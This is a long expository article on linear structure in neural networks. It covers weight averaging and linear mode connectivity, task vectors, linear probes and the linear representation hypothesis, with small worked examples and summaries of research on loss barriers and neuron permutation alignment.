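# Linear mode connectivity and linear probing as evidence of linear structure in neural networks

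## Three senses in which a neural network might be linear

"Linear structure" is a loose name for a group of findings that adding and scaling the numbers inside a trained neural network can give useful results. Researchers have averaged the weights of two networks and obtained a third that performs about as well. They have added together the weight changes that separate rounds of training made to one network, and they have recovered facts about an input from a network's internal state using only a weighted sum. This is somewhat surprising, because engineers deliberately put nonlinear steps into neural networks, which could do very little without them.

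A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(kx) = kf(x) for all x and y and every number k. Much of the confusion about "linear" networks comes from not saying what f and x are. The x could be a photograph, the list of numbers that training adjusts, or a list of the photograph's properties. A network can be close to linear in one of these and far from linear in the others.

### A network small enough to check by hand

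Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the output is the distance |x₁ − x₂|. If both inputs are bits, the output is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree.

The *weights* are the multipliers: 1 and −1 into the upper neuron, −1 and 1 into the lower one, and 1 and 1 into the output. Together they form the vector θ = (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1). The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input, here the pair (h₁, h₂). The input (1, 0) produces the activations (1, 0), and (1, 1) produces (0, 0). The weights are fixed once training ends, while the activations depend on the input.

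This network is not linear. It returns 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but for their sum, (1, 1), it returns 0 instead of 2. The ReLU makes it nonlinear. Without the ReLU, y would be (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁), which is zero for every input. Removing the nonlinearity has a similar effect in a network of any size. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, works this out for the two-layer blocks inside language models. Without the nonlinearity, W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals Ax + b, with A = W₂W₁ and b = W₂b₁ + b₂, so the two layers are equivalent to one.

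Training starts from random weights and lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired outputs, averaged over examples. The usual method is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). Each step draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient ∇L, which is the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. The weights at the end of the run are a *solution*. A second run, from another random start or with the examples in another order, ends at different weights. Large networks usually go through two stages of training. *Pretraining* uses a huge and varied dataset, and *fine-tuning* continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose.

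### Lines, sums and directions

Suppose two training runs end at weights θ_A and θ_B. The straight line between them consists of the weights (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, for t from 0 to 1, and every point on it is a network that one can build and test. The two networks are usually called linear mode connected, as in *BUMP* (2026), if the loss stays about as low along the line as at its ends (a loss barrier near zero).

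The small network has such a line. Let θ_A be the weights above, and let θ_B be the same weights except that those going into the upper neuron are doubled and the one coming out of it is halved. This doesn't change the output, because ReLU(2a) = 2·ReLU(a). In the network halfway between them, the upper neuron has weights of 1.5 and −1.5 going in and 0.75 coming out, so for the input (1, 0) the network returns 1.125, where both ends return 1. Its mean squared error over the four possible pairs of bits is about 0.004, compared with 0.5 for a network that always returns 0. The halfway network is still as nonlinear in its input as the networks at the two ends, and it still returns 0 for (1, 1). The output isn't linear in the weights either, because then the halfway network would return exactly 1 for (1, 0). The nearly flat line shows only that the loss stays low between these two points. Most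 pairs of solutions have a higher loss between them. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers typically find linear mode connectivity when the two networks shared the early part of their training or after their weights have been aligned, and otherwise the midpoint often has a very high loss.

A different claim is that one can add the weight changes from two fine-tuning runs to the pretrained weights θ₀ and get a network that does both tasks. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) and *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) both call each change, the fine-tuned weights minus θ₀, a *task vector*. Suppose one run teaches the small network to double its answer when x₁ is larger, by raising the upper neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 2, and another teaches it to triple its answer when x₂ is larger, by raising the lower neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 3. Adding both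 changes gives y = 2h₁ + 3h₂, which does both tasks exactly. It returns 2 for (1, 0), 3 for (0, 1) and 0 for (1, 1), so again the function from input to output is not linear.

Adding the weight changes from two fine-tuning runs does not necessarily add their effects. Suppose one run doubles the weights into the upper neuron and the other doubles the weight out of it. Each run alone raises the output for (1, 0) from 1 to 2. Adding the two effects would give 3, but applying both weight changes gives 4, because the network multiplies weights in successive layers. When the effects of real fine-tuning runs do add, that is therefore an empirical finding about those runs.

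The remaining claim, which concerns activations rather than weights, is that each feature has its own direction in activation space. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as a sentence being in French or, in the small network, x₁ being larger than x₂. In that network, the direction (1, 0) stands for "x₁ is larger" and (0, 1) for "x₂ is larger". A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a feature. When x₁ and x₂ are bits, the probe h₁ + h₂ recovers whether they differ. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ themselves can separate the pairs that differ from the pairs that agree, whatever the threshold, so the probe relies on the nonlinear transformation that the ReLUs have already applied to the input.

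### Millidge's list

In April 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge gathered findings of all these kinds in a blog post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*. Millidge called the idea "pretty speculative" and listed fifteen items as circumstantial evidence for it.

Some items are about averaging weights. People merge models fine-tuned from the same starting point. A moving average over the checkpoints of one training run beats any single checkpoint. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, take weighted sums of the weights of what the post describes as totally different models. Other items, task vectors and LoRAs, are about adding changes to the weights. LoRAs are fine-tuning changes stored compactly as a product of two thin matrices, and users "add and mix" them with roughly the results they expect. The largest group is about activations. Linear probes work fairly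 well, even an unsupervised one for whether a statement is true. Erasing a linear subspace can often remove a concept from a model. In older image generators, moving along different directions in the internal space gives a face sunglasses or long hair.

Millidge's interest in linearity was practical. If networks are mostly linear inside, finding the right directions would let people amplify, delete or monitor a feature without first working out the whole mechanism. The post's example of monitoring is a lie detector.

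The post offers several guesses about why training would produce this kind of linear structure. Perhaps the useful abstractions in the world are themselves additive, or SGD favors simple functions and linear ones are simple. Additive representations may also generalize and compress better, which matters for a network trained on a huge and varied data set. Architectures may have evolved toward linearity too, since strongly nonlinear functions are hard to learn with SGD and ReLU is only barely nonlinear. Millidge also raises the possibility that people find linear features because those are the ones they can see.

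One further guess is precise enough to follow through. Very large networks may move so little from their starting weights θ₀ that a first-order approximation describes them:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇_θ f(x; θ₀) · τ

If this held, the effects of two weight changes on the output would add. The line between two low-loss sets of weights would also have low loss, because with common loss functions the loss at any point on the line could be no higher than the weighted average of the losses at its ends. The approximation would therefore explain both findings about weights without any assumption about x. A commenter on the post made the same distinction with the function a·sin(x) + b·cos(y), which is linear in a and b but not in x and y. However, the approximation would not explain why features should be directions in activation space, and it fits real networks badly. Another commenter cited work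 showing that the relevant gradients keep changing throughout training and that realistic networks improve with scale faster than the approximation predicts. Millidge conceded that the explanation was "bad in its specifics" and gave a self-described uncalibrated estimate of 90% for the linear share of feature representations.

Millidge returned to the question in December 2023 in *Learning linear representations through implicit subspace selection*, which proposes that SGD is a weak optimizer that can make progress only in the few subspaces of the weights where the problem is nearly convex. On this view, networks end up with linear representations because SGD can reach them. Millidge described the idea as "basically shower thoughts" and was unsure what new predictions it made.

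### What the test would test

One commenter on the April post asked whether the f and the x were activations, weights, changes in weights, or meanings of some kind. Another proposed testing a network trained to classify photographs by computing f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) and f(kx) − kf(x) for many images, then comparing the results with the typical distance between the outputs for two unrelated images. If the network is almost linear, the differences should be very small by comparison. The second commenter expected them not to be, and called the evidence on the list "a big non sequitur".

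The small network passes the scaling half of such a test for positive k, as any ReLU network without constant terms does, but fails the addition half by 2. So only the addition half would be informative for networks of that type.

A third reader suggested that the post was really about features being directions, or about other linear properties of weights and activations, such as linear mode connectivity and linear probing, rather than about the input–output function. Millidge agreed, saying it was "clearly false" that the input–output map is linear. Millidge then described, as an oversimplification, a nonlinear encoder that turns the input x into an internal vector z and a nonlinear decoder that turns z into the output. The linear structure is in the space of z. Adding two z's, or stretching one along some direction, should make the decoder produce an output with the corresponding features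 combined or strengthened. For example, adding the internal vectors for two objects should yield a picture containing both. Millidge remarked that the same thing works for weight differences from fine-tuning, for instance in style transfer.

The skeptical reader was right about the claim as first stated, since nothing on the list bears on whether f(x + y) equals f(x) + f(y) for whole images. The reply defends a narrower claim about z, but that claim concerns activations, and about half of the relevant evidence concerns weights. Weight differences can also be added, but this is only an interesting parallel until someone shows that one kind of addition produces the other.

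The encoder–decoder picture also needs some constraint on the encoder. Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, build networks of the form f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A·g_x(x)), where A is a matrix and g_x and g_y are invertible nonlinear networks. Such an f is exactly linear if addition of inputs is redefined as x ⊕ x′ = g_x⁻¹(g_x(x) + g_x(x′)), and addition of outputs is redefined in the same way using g_y. They prove that networks of this form can fit any finite training set as closely as one likes. So a claim that only requires some nonlinear encoder into a linear space rules out almost nothing. Millidge's claim is substantive because the space is a layer of an ordinary network that nobody designed to be additive, and because people can name in advance the features that add up there.

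### Measuring the parts

Researchers have since run something close to the proposed test on pieces of language models. These models are mostly *transformers*, stacks of blocks in which each block adds its output to a running vector for every token, or piece of a word. Each block contains a feed-forward network, similar to the one above but larger. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) ran text through three small models, recorded each feed-forward network's inputs and outputs, and computed how much of the variation in the outputs the best linear map (plus a constant) explains.

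How well the linear map fits varies widely between blocks and between models. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it explains 99.6% of the variation at block 2 and 22% at block 8, counting from zero. At block 1 it explains 95% in GPT-2 but 45% in Pythia-160m, which has the same width, depth and type of nonlinearity. Swapping in the linear map at block 1 raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.1 points in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia-160m. So how linear a block is depends on what it learned. Balogh found the same unevenness in larger models. Replacing any single layer's feed-forward network with a linear map raises perplexity by at most 3.7% in GPT-2 Large, while doing so in the first layer of Pythia-2.8B raises it by 513%.

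Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues report a higher figure in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They found an almost perfect linear relation between the activations of successive layers, with a similarity score of 0.99. Much of that similarity comes from the running vector, because each block adds a comparatively small output to a copy of its input. Successive layers therefore look alike whatever the block computes, and removing the copied part lowers the score.

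These measurements make networks look more linear than the reader's test would, because they cover only activations that real text produces. As one commenter pointed out, the sum of two photographs is a double exposure, and there is no obvious right answer for it. Even on activations from real text, only some blocks of some small models are almost linear, and neighboring blocks are far from linear.

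### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim about activations has a name and a standard form. The *linear representation hypothesis*, in the notation of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, lightly adapted, is

h(x) = z₁(x)·a₁ + z₂(x)·a₂ + … + z_m(x)·a_m

Here h(x) is the vector of activations at some layer for the input x, z_i(x) is how strongly feature i is present, and a_i is that feature's fixed direction. The modern version goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), who wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the z_i are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from features to activations is linear. They expected that step to be linear because a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. The number of features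 m may exceed the number of dimensions, which they call *superposition*. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere slightly.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original wording, later acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it conflated two ideas. The first is that each feature occupies a single direction. The second, which Olah considers much deeper, is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Addition and scaling are the two conditions that define a linear function, where x is the list of features.

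Reading features out linearly is a separate property, which requires a vector b_i whose product with h(x) is close to z_i(x). The formula does not guarantee that such a vector exists. Garg and colleagues show that if at most k of the m features are present at a time, roughly k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to store them so that some nonlinear procedure can recover them. Recovering them with linear probes requires a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k².

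The linear representation hypothesis can also be a claim about all features or only some. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but almost nothing could refute the weak one, so they propose that anyone making the claim should name the model, layer, feature and data. They also counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and treat the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, because a direction added to activations and a probe used to read them are different mathematical objects, even when both are lists of numbers of the same length.

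None of these versions involves the weights θ. Evidence that two networks' weights can be averaged, or that weight changes combine additively, is therefore relevant to the hypothesis only if something connects the weights to the directions a_i.

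## Straight lines between networks that share part of their training

Averaging two networks' weights works only if the loss is low at the midpoint of the line between them. Sharing the early part of training can make that loss low, and in one case sharing the first 1.5% was enough.

### The loss barrier

Write θ(t) for the point (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B on the line between two solutions. The usual measure, from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compares the highest point on the line with the mean of its two ends:

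barrier = max over t of L(θ(t)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

Frankle and colleagues used the error rate for L. *BUMP* gives the same formula for the loss, and a matching one for accuracy, which subtracts the lowest accuracy on the line from the average accuracy of the ends. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, instead compare each point with the *chord*, the loss it would have if the loss changed at a constant rate from one end to the other:

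barrier = max over t of [L(θ(t)) − (1 − t)L(θ_A) − tL(θ_B)]

The two formulas can disagree. Suppose the solutions have losses of 0.20 and 0.40, and someone tests three networks between them:

| t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Chord | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Loss minus chord | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12 when measured against the mean loss of the two ends, and 0.07 when measured against the chord. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, subtract the loss at the worse end, which gives 0.02.

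If the loss had risen steadily from 0.20 to 0.40 with no bump, the chord formula would give zero, but the mean formula would still give 0.10. For this reason, *BUMP* restricts the mean formula to pairs with about the same loss, where all three versions agree. The small network from the previous section is such a case because both ends have zero loss.

How close to zero the barrier has to be for *linear mode connectivity* (LMC) is a matter of convention, and papers differ.

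### Curved paths

LMC is a special case of an earlier finding. In 2018 Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues separately reported that a curve of low loss can join two solutions even when the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. One such curve, a quadratic Bézier curve, is

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B

The ends stay fixed while an optimizer adjusts θ_M until the loss is low all along the curve. Draxler and colleagues started from the straight line and bent it step by step until every point had low loss.

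These results changed how researchers pictured the loss, since solutions had seemed to lie at the bottoms of separate valleys. But a low-loss curve is weaker evidence of simple structure than a low-loss straight line, because the bend θ_M has as many adjustable parameters as the network and a straight line has none. A low-loss curve also gives no reason to expect that averaging the two networks' weights will work, because the average is the midpoint of the straight line, and the curve can go around it.

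It is also unclear how independent the networks in the 2018 work were. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* that the training script Garipov's group released starts every run from identical weights unless the user changes the random seed. When they ran the script twice without changing the seed, the corresponding layers of the two networks had cosine similarities between 0.45 and 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. With different seeds, the similarities were close to zero.

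Garipov's method then failed to join two networks with different seeds. The training loss on the curve rose above 1.15. An image classifier's loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, is typically about 2.3 before training and 0.01 after. Draxler's method did not do much better, with peaks between 0.5 and 1.5 in four attempts. Tian and colleagues conclude that Garipov's published curves joined closely related networks. They infer this from the script, not from the original networks, but the failed attempt supports it.

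Their own method joins networks with different seeds. It moves a few layers at a time slightly toward the other solution, rescales the weights to undo the shrinkage that averaging causes, and retrains briefly until the loss is low again. On ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the training loss stayed below 0.1 along the whole path, and below 0.006 after more tuning. The loss on unseen images rose along the path. Building the path took the equivalent of at least 3,584 passes through the training data, compared with 30 to train the network. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* reports similar paths for an image generator and for a small model that matches pictures with captions.

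Separately trained solutions probably belong to one connected low-loss region, at least in small networks, but finding a low-loss path between them can take far more work than training them did.

### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle and colleagues wanted to know how much the randomness of SGD affects where training ends. They called their procedure *instability analysis*:

1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
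2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own random order of examples and its own random alterations to the images.
4. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two results, and subtract the mean error of the ends from the highest value.
5. Average over nine combinations of starting weights and training runs, and call the network stable at step k if the result is below 2%.

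The 2% margin allows for noise and matches the increases in error along the curved paths from 2018. Tian and colleagues call the copying step *spawning*.

With k = 0, the copies share their random starting weights but no training. For all but one of the networks, the error at some points on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing (90% for CIFAR-10), even though both copies were accurate. The exception was LeNet, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, where the error rose by less than one percentage point.

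The barrier shrank as k grew and disappeared early in training. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 became stable after 1,000 of its 63,000 training steps (1.5%) and ResNet-20 after 2,000 (3%). Two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, took longer. Inception-v3 became stable after 16% of training and ResNet-50 after 20%. These figures are for error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable somewhat later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any k that Frankle and colleagues tried.

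The barrier has to vanish eventually, since two copies made after the last step are identical. Copies made later also have less training left in which to drift apart. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues gave every copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run, with the learning-rate schedule restarted, however late they had made the copy. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. So the barrier depends on the state the network has reached by step k, rather than the amount of training that follows.

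If two copies share a short stretch of training, the loss stays low along the straight line between them, even though the networks are still far from finished when they separate. Sharing only the starting weights is enough only in very easy problems, such as recognizing digits. Something in the shared training therefore determines which low-loss region the copies end up in, if two networks count as being in the same region when the loss stays low along the line between them. The experiment does not show what it is.

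Stability is also related to *pruning*, the removal of a network's smallest weights. Frankle and colleagues trained a network, pruned it, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained it again. ResNet-20 with 17% of its weights left ended 3.2 points below its full accuracy. With a lower learning rate, or one that increased gradually at the start, it kept its full accuracy with only 9% left. Across their experiments, the heavily pruned networks reached full accuracy only when they were stable, meaning that two copies trained on different data orders had no barrier between them. Resetting the weights to values from early in training, instead of their initial values, made the larger networks stable and accurate after pruning. A barrier therefore seems to help predict how training will go, as well as whether averaging will work.

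### Fine-tuning from one pretrained model

Two fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model share a long stretch of training before they separate, so one would expect the loss to stay low along the straight line between them. In *What Is Being Transferred in Transfer Learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found no loss barrier between two image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but they did find one between two models trained on the same task from random weights.

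Wortsman and colleagues turned this into a practical method in *Model Soups* (2022). People who fine-tune a model usually try many settings, such as different learning rates, and keep only the best result. Instead, they averaged the weights of the fine-tuned models. In the "greedy" version, they added models one at a time, from most to least accurate, and kept each one only if it did not lower the averaged model's accuracy on held-out data. The averaged model often beat the best single model and took no more compute to run.

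A low barrier alone would not produce that improvement, because it guarantees only that the average is about as good as the networks being averaged. For the average to be better, the loss has to dip between them, as it would if they lay on different sides of a bowl. With a loss of θ², for example, solutions at −0.1 and 0.1 average to zero, where the loss is lowest.

Song and Zheng explain the benefit of a shared starting point mainly by distance. Suppose the slope of the loss never changes by more than C per unit of distance moved. Then

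L(½(θ_A + θ_B)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)] ≤ (C/8)·‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

The bound holds because adding (C/2)‖θ‖² to such a loss makes it convex, and a convex function is never higher at a midpoint than the average of its ends. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so ‖θ_A − θ_B‖ is small and the loss at the midpoint cannot be much higher than the average loss at the ends. Song and Zheng add that pretraining has given each neuron a role, so averaging combines neurons that do similar things. Networks trained from different random starts lack this correspondence between neurons.

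The bound also suggests that longer fine-tuning should make barriers higher, and *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that it does. Barriers between language models fine-tuned with LoRA grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even at five times a reference duration. The paper calls this moderate and suggests that LoRA's compact form limits the weight changes, keeping the models close to their common origin. "Moderate" is rather generous, because a rise of 0.35 makes perplexity about 42% higher if the loss is the usual cross-entropy in natural logarithms. It would be more accurate to say that such models remain usable when averaged than to say that they have LMC.

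In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tested the straight lines between a model and its own fine-tuned checkpoints. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems for 20,000 steps and saved 15 checkpoints. They then measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, at four points on the line between the original model and each checkpoint. Accuracy changed smoothly along every line, without a pronounced dip.

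The result was very different for Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model made by training Qwen2.5 on about 5.5 trillion more tokens. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved 63.4% of a set of short programming problems, and the coding model of the same size solved 68.8%, but a model 40% of the way between them solved 18.2%. The average score on four general tests also fell, from 68.8% and 65.1% for those two models to 43.8% for the one between them. The 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern.

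This doesn't contradict the control experiment of Frankle and colleagues, in which more training after the split made no difference. They interpolated between two siblings, while Baumann and colleagues interpolated between parent and child. Two siblings could both move far from their parent and still have low loss along the line between them. But the result shows that shared pretraining is not enough to guarantee a line without a barrier, and some ordinary fine-tuned models also have barriers between them.

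When loss stays low along the line between two networks, the networks in between can be useful. Baumann and colleagues trained GPT-2 on ten kinds of text in turn, with 512 batches of each, and after each kind moved the weights only 60% of the way to their new values. Averaged over all ten kinds, this improved the model's predictions by 0.463 bits per token, compared with 0.386 when they kept the whole change. Lowering the learning rate by the same proportion gave 0.412, so smaller steps account for only part of the advantage. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) interpolates between a model that answers directly and one that reasons at length first, and uses LMC to argue that the models in between should work.

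### When the training method differs

Most of these experiments used the same optimizer for both networks. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct with two methods that have little in common.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and gradient steps make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. *Evolution strategies* (ES) use no gradients. Each step makes 30 variants of the model by adding random noise to all the weights, then scores each variant on the task. It then moves the weights by a weighted average of the noise, where noise from variants that scored above average counts positively and noise from the others counts negatively.

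Hoy and colleagues trained the model with each method on four tasks in turn: arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. The two methods reached similar accuracy but made very different changes to the weights. After the first task, ES had moved the weights a distance of 87.28 and GRPO had moved them 1.00. The changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of around 0.0001. Yet accuracy changed smoothly along the line between the two solutions, and models on the line were often at least as accurate as both solutions.

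The explanation Hoy and colleagues give is that ES mostly wanders at random. If nearly all directions in weight space have no effect on the score, the scores carry no information about those directions, and the weights take a random walk along them. The expected squared distance after T steps is then

α²·T·d / N

where α is the step size, d the number of weights and N the number of variants. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and d of about 4 billion, the distance comes to 86.6, very close to the 87.28 that Hoy and colleagues measured. After all four tasks, or 400 steps, the formula gives 173.2 and the measured distance was 173.0. Nothing in the formula was fitted to these distances, so this is strong evidence that the movement is mostly random.

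In this account, both methods make the same small useful change, and ES adds a large irrelevant one. Moving along the line only adds or removes the irrelevant part, so accuracy stays the same. The reported cosine similarity fits this account less well. If the ES change contained the whole GRPO change, the similarity would be about 1/87, or 0.011, which is roughly a hundred times the reported value. Either much of GRPO's change is also irrelevant to the tasks, or the two methods improved the model in different ways that happen to combine well, and the theory does not determine which.

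The experiment shows that distance alone cannot explain low barriers. The squared distance between the two solutions after the first task is about 7,600, compared with 2 for two changes of GRPO's size at right angles, so the bound from the previous subsection would allow a barrier 3,800 times as high. No barrier appeared, because the bound assumes the worst curvature in every direction and the loss is nearly flat in most of them. Flat loss along the line is also weak evidence that a network's structure is linear, since it may show only that most changes to the weights have little effect on the tasks tested.

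They do make a difference elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the ES model fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while the GRPO model rose to 78.3%. Hoy and colleagues measured accuracy rather than loss, and at only three points between the ends. Accuracy depends only on whether answers are right, not on how confident the model was, so they could have missed a modest rise in loss.

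Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of the optimizer on models that share no training. They trained small GPT-2 models from separate random starts with either AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, or Muon, a newer one that spreads each step more evenly across the directions of a weight matrix. Even after matching the models' internal parts as well as they could, they found barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 on straight lines between models trained with the same optimizer. Adding one bend to the line and training the bend's position reduced these barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

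A path with one bend also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model. The loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end and 3.48 at the Muon end, and it never exceeded 3.55 at any reported point. The *stable rank*, which measures how evenly a weight matrix spreads its strength across directions, rose steadily along the path from 60.6 to 139.9. The choice of optimizer thus measurably affects the weights, but a low-loss path can still connect the two optimizers' solutions.

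In very small networks, solutions found by different optimizers can be disconnected from each other. When training with weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) converges, AdamW limits the size of each weight, while Muon limits how much a whole weight matrix can stretch its input. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a wide enough two-layer ReLU network, the perfect solutions that satisfy either limit form a connected set. But they also construct a problem for a network with two neurons where the AdamW solutions and the Muon solutions lie in separate pieces. Every path between these pieces, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least ½. The example depends on a specially chosen dataset, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

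The two studies suggest that shared training matters more than a shared optimizer. ES and GRPO are very different methods, but when both started from the same pretrained model, no barrier appeared between the fine-tuned models. The GPT-2 models trained with the same optimizer had no training in common, and barriers remained between them even after alignment. The comparison is loose because one study measured accuracy after brief fine-tuning and the other measured loss after a full pretraining run. A more direct test would be to copy one partly trained GPT-2 and finish one copy with AdamW and the other with Muon.

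## Aligning networks trained from different random starts

Two networks that share no training usually have a high loss barrier between them, but some of that barrier may come from how their neurons are ordered rather than from what they learned. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so two training runs can learn the same features in different neurons. Averaging their weights then mixes unrelated neurons.

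### One function, two orders

Take a network with one input, two neurons and one output. Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), so it computes

f_A(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

Network B has input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), so it computes

f_B(x) = −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) = x

Networks A and B contain the same two neurons in opposite orders. Averaging their weights makes every weight zero, so the output is zero for every x. More generally, the network a fraction t of the way from A to B computes (1 − 2t)²x, so the output falls to x/4 a quarter of the way along. If we swap B's two neurons, moving each neuron's input and output weights together, B still computes x, but its weights are now identical to A's, so the barrier disappears.

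This freedom to reorder neurons is called *permutation symmetry*. Suppose a layer with weights W₁ and constant terms b₁ feeds a layer with weights W₂. A permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, reorders the first layer if one replaces W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it makes no difference whether P comes before or after it:

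W₂Pᵀ·ReLU(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂PᵀP·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

A layer of h neurons can be ordered in h! ways, and the total for a network is the product of these counts across its layers. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50. The starting weights for all the neurons in a layer are drawn from the same distribution, so the arrangement a training run ends in is a matter of chance.

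### The conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that the order of the neurons accounts for essentially the whole barrier. In their informal version, most SGD solutions belong to a set of networks whose neurons can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two networks. The formal version applies only to networks above some unspecified width. Read literally, the informal version means that each network needs a single neuron order that works with all the others at once, whereas most experiments align only one pair.

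The conjecture does not address the other symmetry of ReLU networks, rescaling, such as doubling the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it. Entezari and colleagues argue that SGD tends to balance the sizes of incoming and outgoing weights, so separate runs should end at similar scales. SGD has no comparable tendency to put the neurons in a particular order.

They proved a version of the conjecture for untrained networks with one hidden layer. Given two such networks with d inputs and h ReLU neurons with random weights, some reordering of the neurons makes the output of the interpolated network match the interpolated outputs of the two originals, up to an error of about h^(−1/(2d+4)). Halving this error takes 2^(2d+4) times as many neurons, which is about 17 million times as many for ten inputs.

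Testing the conjecture on trained networks was harder. Trying every order of neurons is feasible only up to about 16 neurons, which have 2 × 10¹³ orders, so Entezari and colleagues used a randomized search called simulated annealing. This search removed the barrier between some shallow networks that recognize handwritten digits, but made little difference for deeper ones.

They also tested the conjecture indirectly. They randomly shuffled the neurons of one trained network to make copies that satisfy the conjecture by construction, then compared the barriers between these copies with the barriers between separately trained networks. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of barrier were very similar as width, depth and dataset varied, both before and after the search.

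Ainsworth and colleagues object that this result is also compatible with the conjecture being false. Separately trained networks might have barriers that no reordering can remove and that are about as high as the ones shuffling creates. The objection is especially strong for the deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, the barrier between two separately trained ResNet-18s was 0.90 in training error, so the interpolated network did no better than chance. Once both kinds of pair have reached that ceiling, the match between their barriers is only weak evidence about the cause.

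### Three ways to find an order

*Git Re-Basin* provides more direct evidence, because its methods find orders that remove the barrier. There are three of them.

*Activation matching* pairs neurons that respond to the same inputs. One runs n examples through both networks and records a layer's activations in matrices Z_A and Z_B, with one row per neuron. The best order is the P that minimizes ‖Z_A − PZ_B‖². Since reordering doesn't change the length of any row, this is the same as maximizing the sum of the dot products between paired rows. It is an *assignment problem*, like giving each of several workers a different job. Taking the best match first can go wrong, as with these scores:

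| | B's neuron 1 | B's neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's neuron 1 | 9 | 8 |
| A's neuron 2 | 8 | 1 |

Choosing the pair that scores 9 first leaves only the pair that scores 1, for a total of 10, while the other pairing totals 16. Standard algorithms find the best assignment quickly, and one can solve the assignment for each layer separately.

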